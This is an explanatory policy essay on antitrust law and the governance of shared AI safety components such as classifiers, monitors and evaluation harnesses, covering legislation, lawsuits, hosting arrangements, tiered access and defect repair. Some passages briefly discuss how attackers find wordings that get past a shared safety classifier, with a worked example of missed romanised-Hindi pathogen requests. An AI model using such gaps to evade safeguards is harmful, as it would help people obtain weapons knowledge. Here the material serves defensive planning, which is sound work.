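Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust lawsuits were discouraging joint research. In 1993 it extended the Act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing, building prototypes and exchanging research information, so developing a classifier or harness together should fit.

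The companies get further protection if they notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A plaintiff who wins can then collect only actual losses, not triple that amount. In the subscription example, the companies would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. This protection applies only to conduct covered by the notice, and the government publishes the companies' names and the purpose of their project.

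The Act doesn't protect agreements to divide markets or restrict how the participants sell their products. A joint project to build a classifier can qualify for protection, but a promise not to sell models without the classifier probably can't. Felstead (2025) points out that the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or performing a contract. An engineer at A who phones a friend at B about a new attack has no contract, so the guarantee doesn't apply. This gap is serious for urgent warnings but minor for shared components, because A and B need a contract anyway to settle who owns their joint work.

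Some AI organisations have filed notices under the Act, such as MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, including one for the safety of chatbots' answers. Its founding members include Google, Microsoft and Meta. The leading developers are not known to have filed a notice for a shared classifier or monitor.

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards, if they have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies taking part. A standards body that approved a minimum error rate could limit the damages it owed, while A and B, which voted for the rate, could still owe three times the losses.

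Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter before carrying it out. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to state its intentions. In 2014 it told the security company CyberPoint that it didn't intend to challenge a platform on which companies would share reports of cyber incidents and ways to fix them. Even with a favourable letter, customers and state governments can sue, and the department can change its position.

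Reviews often take months, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article that argues for new legislation. But reviews can be faster. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days.

Some monitors may already have stronger protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they give each other a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. A monitor that detects stolen passwords could well count as one, but a classifier for questions about nerve agents almost certainly doesn't. Congress let the Act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it with short extensions, so a company should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

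### Guidelines without a replacement

From 2000 to 2024, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* described how the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would judge joint projects. The guidelines had "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered competitors with a combined market share of at most 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work.

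Felstead (2025) doubts that these zones would have helped the leading developers. He is probably right about market share, since A and B could easily exceed 20% together, but he may be too pessimistic about research on classifiers. OpenAI, Meta, the developers of Qwen3Guard and the developers of Granite Guardian have all released general safety classifiers. A joint general classifier from two other companies would therefore have faced at least four alternatives, but a joint classifier for nuclear weapons would have faced far fewer.

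The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines had fallen behind court decisions and relied on outdated methods, and that the safe harbours might have no basis in law, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

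In February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. The inquiry covers every industry, but several organisations asked for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, devoted its comment to cooperation on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for more certainty about standards and safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the 20% safe harbour back and a 25% one for research. It also wants the agencies to confirm that they will judge safety standards open to everyone on equal terms under the rule of reason.

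These requests are mostly about tools, tests and standards, so new guidelines could help A and B directly. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement appears to have come out since.

### What the Frontier Model Forum told Congress

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about risks. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, has since testified that antitrust law limits what members can discuss.

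Meserole's example was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through deceptive accounts. Just Security quotes Meserole saying that the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

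Meserole's statement is the best public evidence that antitrust law holds back cooperation, because it describes conversations that hadn't happened. It concerns sharing information about suspicious accounts and what to do about them, which is closer to sharing a monitor than to slowing down development. The members have a plausible reason for caution, since customers might call it a boycott if the members agreed to cut them off. Sharing only software that detects suspicious behaviour would be safer, provided each company decided for itself whom to block.

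### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, with two sponsors from the House of Representatives. The bill covers both tools and slowdowns, under different conditions.

For tools, it would exempt companies that exchange information or "assistance" to address certain AI security risks. Assistance includes software, which could mean a classifier, a monitor or a harness. The risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, theft or distillation by hostile countries, and AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down. A's biological-weapons classifier easily fits this list, but a classifier for self-harm or sexual images doesn't, so sharing one would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

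Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing about the risk and the planned restriction. A and B would not have to send this notice before sharing a classifier.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk, with "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serving other purposes. If A charges for the classifier, or gives it away to attract customers to its other services, a plaintiff could argue that A had a substantial commercial purpose. B would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using the classifier for anything else. The exemption would not permit price-fixing or boycotts, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop cooperation that seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

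Neither house of Congress appears to have passed the bill by early December. The bill would clarify the law on sharing weapons classifiers, but would probably legalise very little sharing that is currently illegal. It would have a much greater effect on agreements to delay releases, because these may currently be illegal per se.

### *Buist v. Anthropic* and the officials' response

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the companies didn't need to wait for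 an exemption before starting work.

Four subscribers sued all four companies six days after the essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs will have to prove that the executives made commitments to each other, since several people can each say that a slowdown would be good without agreeing to one. By 3 October, no court had allowed the subscribers to represent a wider class, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

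The lawsuit is about a slowdown, and nothing in the reports suggests that the plaintiffs object to shared tools. Even so, it could make lawyers nervous about ordinary safety work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) presents as work on safety issues. The plaintiffs use his statement as evidence that the companies went ahead with the slowdown despite knowing the antitrust risk. A cautious lawyer might advise A and B to write down exactly what their joint project covers and announce no more than that.

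Federal officials have shown little sympathy for an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson worried that new rules would keep start-ups out while an exemption let the established companies cooperate. In October the administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

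These officials were responding to requests for permission to slow down together. Their comments make a broad exemption look less likely but give little indication of whether they would challenge a shared classifier. Ferguson's vote to keep the old guidelines suggests that he sees some value in telling companies what they may do.

### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

Antitrust law may discourage useful work even when that work is legal. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that the cost and uncertainty may stop companies from trying, even if most projects would survive a lawsuit. An article in Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say privately that in-house lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. A researcher who has to wait weeks for legal approval may give up. The article's writers helped develop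 the Schiff-Banks bill, so they have an interest in describing the problem as serious, and readers can't check what unnamed employees told them. However, Meserole's testimony supports their account.

Lawyers' warnings about antitrust law can deter cooperation that the government has no wish to punish, as happened in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies found that such warnings had made some companies reluctant to share information about attacks. The agencies announced that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing, but Congress still thought an exemption was necessary and passed one the following year.

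Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

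The two sides are often talking about different things, and the sceptics are mostly right about published tools. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, which made the law less certain, but developers then published more safety components than before, including Petri, gpt-oss-safeguard, ADR and Numbat. xAI used Anthropic's harness, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. None of this is known to have led to an antitrust case, so antitrust law can hardly explain why B wouldn't adopt a published classifier.

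The fear of antitrust liability is more reasonable for closer cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that antitrust concerns may have been the reason, though the companies may also have wanted to hide unreleased products from a competitor. No two leading developers are known to have built a classifier together. This could be because lawyers are blocking such projects or because the companies prefer their own classifiers.

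Developers could help settle the question by asking the Justice Department to review a plan for a joint biological-weapons classifier. The plan could leave each company free to use something stronger and choose its own release dates. If the department objected, the developers would at least learn which part of the plan to change. A review that takes months is too slow for an urgent warning, but it is a small delay for a classifier that itself takes months to build. No leading developer is known to have requested such a review.

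## Who should own and govern a shared component

Suppose developer A is willing to share its biological-weapons classifier and the lawyers have approved. Someone still has to hold the code, approve changes and decide who gets a copy. If A does all of this itself, developer B depends on a competitor. If A hands the work over, it needs a host that can do it without leaking the classifier to attackers.

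Five arrangements exist for software of this kind. B stays liable for its own product in all of them, so the column on failure shows who else might pay.

| Host | Who owns the code | Who decides on changes | Who may use it | Who else answers for failure | If the host withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | The agency | Its staff | Anyone, if published | Usually nobody | Others can continue from the last public version |
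| Nonprofit | The nonprofit, if the supplier transfers it | Its staff and board | Anyone, if published | The nonprofit, if negligent, but it has little money | The same, if somebody pays |
| Industry association | Usually the member that wrote it | The members | Members | Whoever the members' contract names | Members keep their copies if the contract allows |
| Single developer | The developer | The developer | Anyone who accepts the licence | The developer, if a court finds a defect | Adopters keep the version they have |
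| Open project with a paid version | The contributors | The project's maintainers | Anyone, but support costs money | The vendor, up to its contract's limit | Customers find another vendor |

### A government body

The British government's harness, Inspect, is the best example of the first arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, lists the institute as author and carries the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0 and likewise excludes the authors' liability to users. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the main package. Contributing doesn't give an outsider a vote, but a user who dislikes a decision can copy the code and maintain a separate version.

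If AISI withdrew, the licence would keep the code available, but someone would still have to maintain it. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, so there is at least one plausible successor. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, looks more fragile because AISI could end its support by not renewing a contract. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, explains that Arcadia Impact runs it under contract to AISI. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, put one three-month contract at £53,000.

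A government institute would be well suited to holding parts of A's classifier because it can employ people with security clearance, store dangerous test cases and judge the results without selling a rival chatbot. But if the institute ran A's classifier as a service, B would have to send customers' conversations to a government, and many customers would object. The institute could give B a copy instead, though developers in other countries might not get one. In the United States, victims would also struggle to sue a federal agency, because the law bars most claims over an agency's policy choices.

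### A nonprofit

ROOST, the nonprofit that helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, started in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. The funding comes to just under $7 million a year, less than the $8 million that one classifier costs B in the earlier example, so ROOST concentrates on the software around classifiers. Its tool Coop queues flagged content for reviewers, and Osprey, which Discord originally wrote for its own use, applies rules to events on a platform.

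ROOST also runs a model community, where people who use open safety models compare results and written policies. If members find that gpt-oss-safeguard performs badly in Yoruba, they can tell OpenAI, but OpenAI, not its nonprofit partner, decides whether to train a better version.

For ROOST to govern A's classifier properly, A would have to transfer the code and weights, license its patents and provide a way to retrain the classifier. A nonprofit that received only the weights could distribute the classifier but would struggle to repair it. This arrangement suits a detector of abusive comments, which A can publish. It would not suit the biological-weapons classifier if the nonprofit insisted on open publication. ROOST also depends on donors, and its founding partners include companies that supply or adopt the tools. Google and OpenAI could stop funding it if they disagreed with a decision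 about A's classifier.

### An industry association

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a nonprofit funded by members' fees, with an operating board of members' representatives. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements favour large companies. According to its *Membership* page, a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these as models that outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. Members must also publish safety guidelines, have a review process that can delay a release, and provide financial support for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a group that studies the most capable models but poor for distributing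 a classifier, because a small developer whose model is slightly behind may need one more than Google does.

The Frontier Model Forum's main advantage is that it already has a confidential channel. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and have used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating biological and cyber risks. The Forum plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to try exchanging information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. A could give its classifier to the other members through this channel without negotiating five separate confidentiality agreements.

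B would get nothing if it were neither a member nor part of the trial. Even among members, the Forum can't easily make A deliver updates, because A helps fund it and can leave. Antitrust law also limits how far members can exclude competitors or bind each other to joint rules.

Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a standards organisation by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar check, B would have to trust a body founded by its largest competitors to judge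 A's classifier fairly.

### Did the nuclear classifier reach other members?

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a useful test of whether a component spreads through the Forum. NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, first spent a year testing whether Claude would give dangerous answers. It then wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic to see it. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on artificial prompts. NNSA checked the labels, and the two repeated the process. They did this without NNSA having to reveal classified information or Anthropic having to reveal users' conversations.

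Anthropic offered the resources to other leading developers in August 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a company spokesperson's view that others could easily implement the tool. No other member of the Frontier Model Forum appears to have announced doing so. In January 2026, the Forum's *Research Update* on nuclear security linked to Anthropic's work only as an example of a possible safeguard. The Forum saw "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures were needed and which industry should take them. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no other member adopted the classifier, since some may have done so in confidence, but one might have expected an announcement after a public offer.

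The Forum's experts concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants, and considered access to material a bigger obstacle for an attacker than knowledge. A developer that agreed with them might have its engineers work on biology first.

Another developer would still have a lot to check after reading the published test results. Anthropic reported a 94.8% detection rate, no false alarms and an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which can all be true only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop puts the total at more than 300, so the test may have included only about 80 harmless prompts. Finding no false alarms in a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%.

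On live traffic, the classifier raised false alarms, for example when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic cleared these conversations with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. In aviation terms, the second tool is an assumption of use, because a developer that copied only the classifier would need another way to clear the false alarms.

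A government partner can also withdraw. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic could presumably have kept running the classifier, but without NNSA nobody with the same knowledge would have been available to update the list. Relations later improved. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, and a wider agreement to supply Claude to government, both in October 2026. Neither side seems to have said what happened to the classifier work.

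### A single developer that keeps control

A developer that publishes a component and keeps control of it can fix it without a committee's approval, and its engineers know the component best. OpenAI publishes and controls gpt-oss-safeguard, and Uber does the same with its monitor, ADR. Adopters can keep using a version released under Apache 2.0 even if the developer later closes the project. But they have no right to the next version, and the developer may keep a better one for itself.

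Anthropic controlled Petri, its harness for finding misbehaviour, for about seven months before handing development to Meridian Labs. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move on 8 May. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI developer so that people would regard its results as neutral. The new version also separates the model that runs the test from the model being tested, so users can change either. This should help companies such as xAI, which had already adapted an earlier version.

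Petri appears to be the only auditing tool from a leading developer to have made this move. Anthropic still describes Bloom, a companion tool for studying one behaviour in depth, as its own, although Petri now works with it. Petri's independence will depend on who funds Meridian and who writes most of the code, and Anthropic's announcement covers neither. Inspect's creator also runs Meridian, so trouble at Meridian could affect both Petri and Inspect, two of the most widely shared harnesses.

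Neutrality matters less for A's classifier than for Petri. B can measure the classifier's errors on its own traffic, but it can't easily tell whether a rival's harness slightly favors the rival's models. B's bigger worry is that A will develop a better classifier and stop updating the shared one. B would still have a working copy, but attackers would gradually learn to get past it. A contract requiring updates for a fixed period would help, though A would probably want payment.

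### Free code with a qualified version

The car industry has tried to combine open-source code with a vendor that customers can hold to a contract. Eclipse S-CORE is an open-source project for the basic software that a car's applications run on, such as the part that passes messages between programs. In June 2025, eleven companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Bosch, agreed to develop this kind of software together because drivers don't choose a car for it. The project writes requirements and tests along with the code so that a vendor can take a version through assessment under the car safety standard ISO 26262.

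S-CORE is young, so Ferrocene, a compiler for the programming language Rust, is a better example of the commercial side. Anyone can download the ordinary Rust compiler for free. In 2023, the testing company TÜV SÜD assessed Ferrocene, a version of it made by the German company Ferrous Systems, and "qualified" it, meaning that engineers can rely on it for safety work under stated conditions. Ferrocene's source code is also free, but customers pay for a fixed version, a manual that sets out the conditions, a list of known problems, and support.

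A vendor could do the same with A's classifier. The vendor would test each version in several languages, publish the error rates, help B choose a threshold and promise to pay some of B's losses. A would do little of this work, and B would have a supplier that isn't a competitor.

The arrangement works less well for classifiers than for compilers because classifiers need to change faster. If an assessment takes two months, the qualified version will always be two months behind the attackers. An assessor could instead approve the vendor's process for retraining and testing, and check only a sample of new versions. Classifiers also have no equivalent of ISO 26262, so "qualified" would mean whatever the vendor and its assessor decided. And a small vendor couldn't pay for a $500 million failure, even if its contract required it to.

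### How PhotoDNA spread

The most successful shared safety component may be PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. The software shrinks an image, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes in each part. The measurements form a hash, or fingerprint, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the image. A company compares each upload's hash with a list of hashes of known illegal images.

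Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. It also licensed the technology free to other companies, after checking who they were. Facebook adopted it in 2011 and Twitter followed. In 2015 Microsoft added an online version, so small companies could check images without installing the software.

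The licence removed the cost and kept the software away from people who might use it to test whether an altered image would escape detection. But the software is useless without a list of hashes, and almost nobody can lawfully collect the images needed to make one. American law deals with this by allowing NCMEC to receive reports containing the images and to give hashes back to online companies. The companies must report apparent abuse material once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it.

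The law also protects a company from most claims over how it reports and preserves the material, unless it acts maliciously or recklessly. Without this protection, a lawyer might have advised against looking, since finding an image creates a duty to report it and a mistaken report could lead to a lawsuit. The protection doesn't cover a failure to detect images, but a separate American law, Section 230, has shielded platforms from many claims about images that users upload. B probably can't rely on Section 230 for answers that its own model writes.

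Free licences and legal protection didn't bring PhotoDNA-style matching to everyone. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes scarce documentation and opaque access processes. It adds that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. A company also needs trained reviewers, records of their decisions and a connection to NCMEC.

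PhotoDNA had an easier job than A's classifier will have. It looks for copies of images that someone has already judged illegal, so companies have little to disagree about. Few customers choose a platform for its hash matching, either. A's classifier must classify new text, including questions that a legitimate biologist might ask. But A could copy PhotoDNA's division of labour, in which Microsoft owned the code and NCMEC and its partners maintained the lists. A government institute could maintain the list of danger signs for biological weapons, much as NNSA did for nuclear weapons, while A maintained the classifier.

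### Access in tiers

A component that is too sensitive to publish can still be available to more than a few large companies. Under tiered access, people get the parts they need on conditions that become stricter as the parts become more dangerous. For A's classifier, the tiers might be:

| What A shares | Who gets it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, languages tested and known limitations | Everyone | None |
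| Verdicts from a classifier that the host runs | Approved developers of any size | They review alerts and don't use the service to practise attacks |
| A copy of the weights | Developers that can protect them | A security inspection, and a duty to report leaks |
| Harmful test cases and training examples | The host and a few cleared experts | They stay on the host's computers |

OpenAI adopted a version of this on 16 November 2026. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for images that hash matching misses because nobody has seen them before. Organisations can use it for free if OpenAI approves their application, and they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI connected the classifier to ROOST's Coop, which provides both functions, so a small company can meet this requirement without paying for software.

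Anyone, approved or not, can read about the classifier's limitations in its model card (OpenAI, 2026), which includes tests with early partners and results for different groups of people. According to ROOST, it is the first model card for a classifier of this material, and it discloses weaker performance on images of the youngest children. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video, and it called for shared, independent benchmarks. An adopter can use this information to plan its own tests before applying.

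The second tier in the table, a hosted service, limits the number of copies. Suppose each company that holds the weights has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six holders, the number of Forum members, and about 70% with 120. The Open Secure AI Alliance, another industry group, had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Giving every member of such a group a copy would come close to publishing the classifier.

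A hosted service also has drawbacks. B would have to send customers' messages to the host, wait for the result and decide what to do during outages. B could share fewer messages by sending only the conversations that its own cheaper classifier flagged, but then the shared classifier would never check any harmful conversations that B's missed. An approved user could also probe the service for weaknesses, so the host would have to limit and log queries.

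### A vote and a copy for smaller developers

Smaller developers need access to a shared component more urgently than they need influence over it, and the host can grant access without influence. It can base access on whether a developer will act on alerts and protect what it receives. This is better than basing access on how capable the developer's model is, because a weaker model can still help someone who knows little biology. The host could charge developers according to their revenue, and give those it turns away written reasons and a chance to appeal.

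Votes are harder to distribute. Suppose six large developers each pay $1 million a year towards A's classifier, and 30 small ones each pay $10,000. If every member has one vote, the small developers have 83% of the votes and could block a change that the large ones badly need. The large developers might then leave and stop paying. If votes are proportional to payments, the large developers have 95% of them and the small ones have no real say.

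FINRA's board is a reasonable compromise. It reserves three elected seats for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large firms, and has more members from outside the industry than from inside it. The host of A's classifier could reserve seats in a similar way and fill the outside seats with virologists, security specialists and people who represent the public. The board would set the conditions of access and decide on broad changes to the harm policy. Engineers would decide on fixes, using tests agreed in advance, because an urgent update shouldn't have to wait for a board meeting.

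Small developers should also be able to keep the previous version for a limited time. A new version might block too many legitimate questions in a language that only a few of them serve, and they could lose customers while waiting for a fix. The limit is necessary because attackers will have had longer to study the old version.

A's biological-weapons classifier probably needs more than one host. A could keep training it, a government institute could hold the test cases and report error rates, and a nonprofit with a mixed board could run the service and approve users. B would then depend less on A's goodwill, and no government would read B's customers' messages. The arrangement would fail if A stopped training, because neither of the other two could easily replace A's engineers and data. A should deposit the training code and examples with the institute at the start and agree in writing that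 another developer may take over.

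## Keeping a shared component working

Whoever hosts A's classifier will spend much of their time repairing it, because attackers will find wordings it misses and adopters mistakes A's tests never covered. Every repair also changes the component that adopters tested.

### One defect, from discovery to repair

Suppose B's reviewers discover that the classifier misses every request about pathogens that people type in Hindi using English letters. These requests account for 10 of the 100 harmful conversations B receives each day.

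B should first protect its own product, for example by sending every conversation in romanised Hindi that mentions a pathogen to a human reviewer. Then it should report the defect privately to the maintainer, because a report on a public bug tracker would show attackers how to get past the classifier at every company that uses it. The report should give the classifier's version, B's threshold and message format, and the number of requests missed. B's experts should write new examples so that B doesn't have to hand over customers' messages.

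The maintainer tries the examples on its own copy of the classifier. If the classifier catches them, the fault is probably in B's setup. If it misses them, the maintainer should warn all adopters before it has a repair, because the others can copy B's stopgap. With ordinary software, engineers often keep quiet until a fix is ready, because users can do little in the meantime. The warning has to name the language and describe the stopgap, but it needn't include working examples.

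The maintainer then retrains the classifier, checks with B that the new version catches the requests, and releases it. Each adopter tests it before relying on it.

| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage and report privately | The adopter that found the defect | 1 day |
| Reproduce the defect | The maintainer | 2 days |
| Warn every adopter and suggest a stopgap | The maintainer | 1 day |
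| Release a new version | The maintainer | 14 days |
| Test and install it | Each adopter | 7 days |
| Publish the defect | The maintainer | Once adopters have updated, and at most 90 days after the report |

With these illustrative limits, adopters are running a repaired classifier 25 days after B finds the defect. Without a warning, another adopter with the same traffic would miss 250 harmful requests in that time. With a warning on the fourth day and a working stopgap, it would miss about 40.

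The 90-day limit comes from ordinary software security. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software and normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. It can add 14 days if a maintainer is making progress on a fix, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities. Ninety days is a reasonable wait before publishing a classifier's defect, but it is far too long to wait before warning adopters, because an attacker can exploit the defect just by typing a sentence.

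### When nobody keeps a list of users

A maintainer can't privately warn adopters it doesn't know about. Apache 2.0 lets people use the software without telling anyone, so the maintainer of a published classifier who finds a flaw may have to choose between saying nothing and posting a warning that attackers will also read. The maintainer also can't tell when everyone has updated, so it never knows when it is safe to publish the details of the flaw.

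In 2014, a researcher at Google found a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The flaw, later called Heartbleed, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords, and about half a million web servers were vulnerable. A few companies, such as CloudFlare, heard early and fixed their servers. Most learned of it on 7 April, when OpenSSL announced the flaw and released the repair. An attacker took roughly 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency within six hours, before the agency shut down its online services.

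Aviation suppliers keep a list of users for this reason. Adopters may not want competitors to see their names on it, so when several projects use a component at once, the FAA lets the supplier put the names in a separate document that only the authorities see. A nonprofit or government host could likewise keep a confidential list of security contacts at the adopters of A's classifier. B would have to pass warnings on to the businesses that use its model.

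### New versions and old evidence

B can either keep the old version, which has a known flaw, or install the new one, which its old test results don't cover. An avionics component similarly loses its acceptance letter when someone changes it. Retraining can alter most of a classifier's weights, so a fix for Hindi could make it miss requests in French.

Version pinning lets B decide when to update. B names an exact version, and its system keeps using that version until B changes it. Without pinning, a classifier that A hosts could change overnight, and B's results would describe software that is no longer running. Pinned versions should have an expiry date, or some adopters will keep running a flawed version for years.

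When an avionics component changes, the FAA requires a change-impact analysis to determine which tests to rerun. This method works well for the code around a classifier. If the maintainer changes only how the software stores its logs, the classifier's verdicts should stay the same. But after the classifier is retrained, adopters should assume any verdict could have changed.

Regression tests rerun old cases to check whether the new version has broken anything. Adopters should compare the versions case by case, because the new one can catch more harmful requests overall and still miss some that the old one caught. For example, if the old version caught 284 of 299 harmful requests and the new one catches 287, it may have gained eight and lost five. If all five are in French, an adopter with French customers needs to know. The maintainer also has to keep these cases out of the training data,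 or the new version may have memorised them.

In a staged release, the new version first runs silently beside the old one. It then makes decisions for 1% of conversations, and later for all of them. At B, 1% is 100,000 conversations a day. If false alarms had risen from 1% to 3%, B would get about 3,000 on the first day instead of 1,000 and could stop the release. But only about one of the 100,000 conversations would be harmful, so B would learn very little about misses from a staged release.

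Often the best compromise is to leave the old classifier unchanged and add a small one for romanised Hindi, blocking a request if either flags it. This can't add misses, so B's earlier evidence about misses still holds and B only has to check for extra false alarms. Adding a classifier can't fix a defect that causes too many false alarms, and dozens of additions would themselves cause too many. Every few months, the maintainer can build the accumulated repairs into a retrained version that adopters test thoroughly.

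### Correcting a harness

Suppose two of a harness's 40 hacking puzzles are impossible because a file is missing. Last year's model solved 20 puzzles, or 50%. The maintainer restores the file, and this year's model solves 22, or 55%. The new model may be better at hacking, or the increase may come entirely from the two repaired puzzles.

The developer can compare the models on the 38 unchanged puzzles, or rerun the old model on the repaired set if it still has access to that model. A mistake in the marking code is easier to correct, because the developer can re-mark the stored answers. Laboratories should therefore keep their logs and publish the harness version with every score.

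Leaving a broken test unfixed to preserve the comparison would be worse, because the test would understate what every later model can do. If a developer has promised stronger security for any model that scores 55%, those two puzzles determine whether the promise applies.

### Paying for upkeep

The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's released code for about two years before anyone reported it. At the time, OpenSSL received around $2,000 a year in donations and paid its one full-time developer mostly from consulting work. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote that it needed at least half a dozen full-time developers.

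Within weeks of the announcement, more than a dozen technology companies had promised $3.9 million over three years for important open-source projects, and part of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The companies could have afforded this before Heartbleed, but each had left the cost to the others. Companies that adopt a free classifier might do the same.

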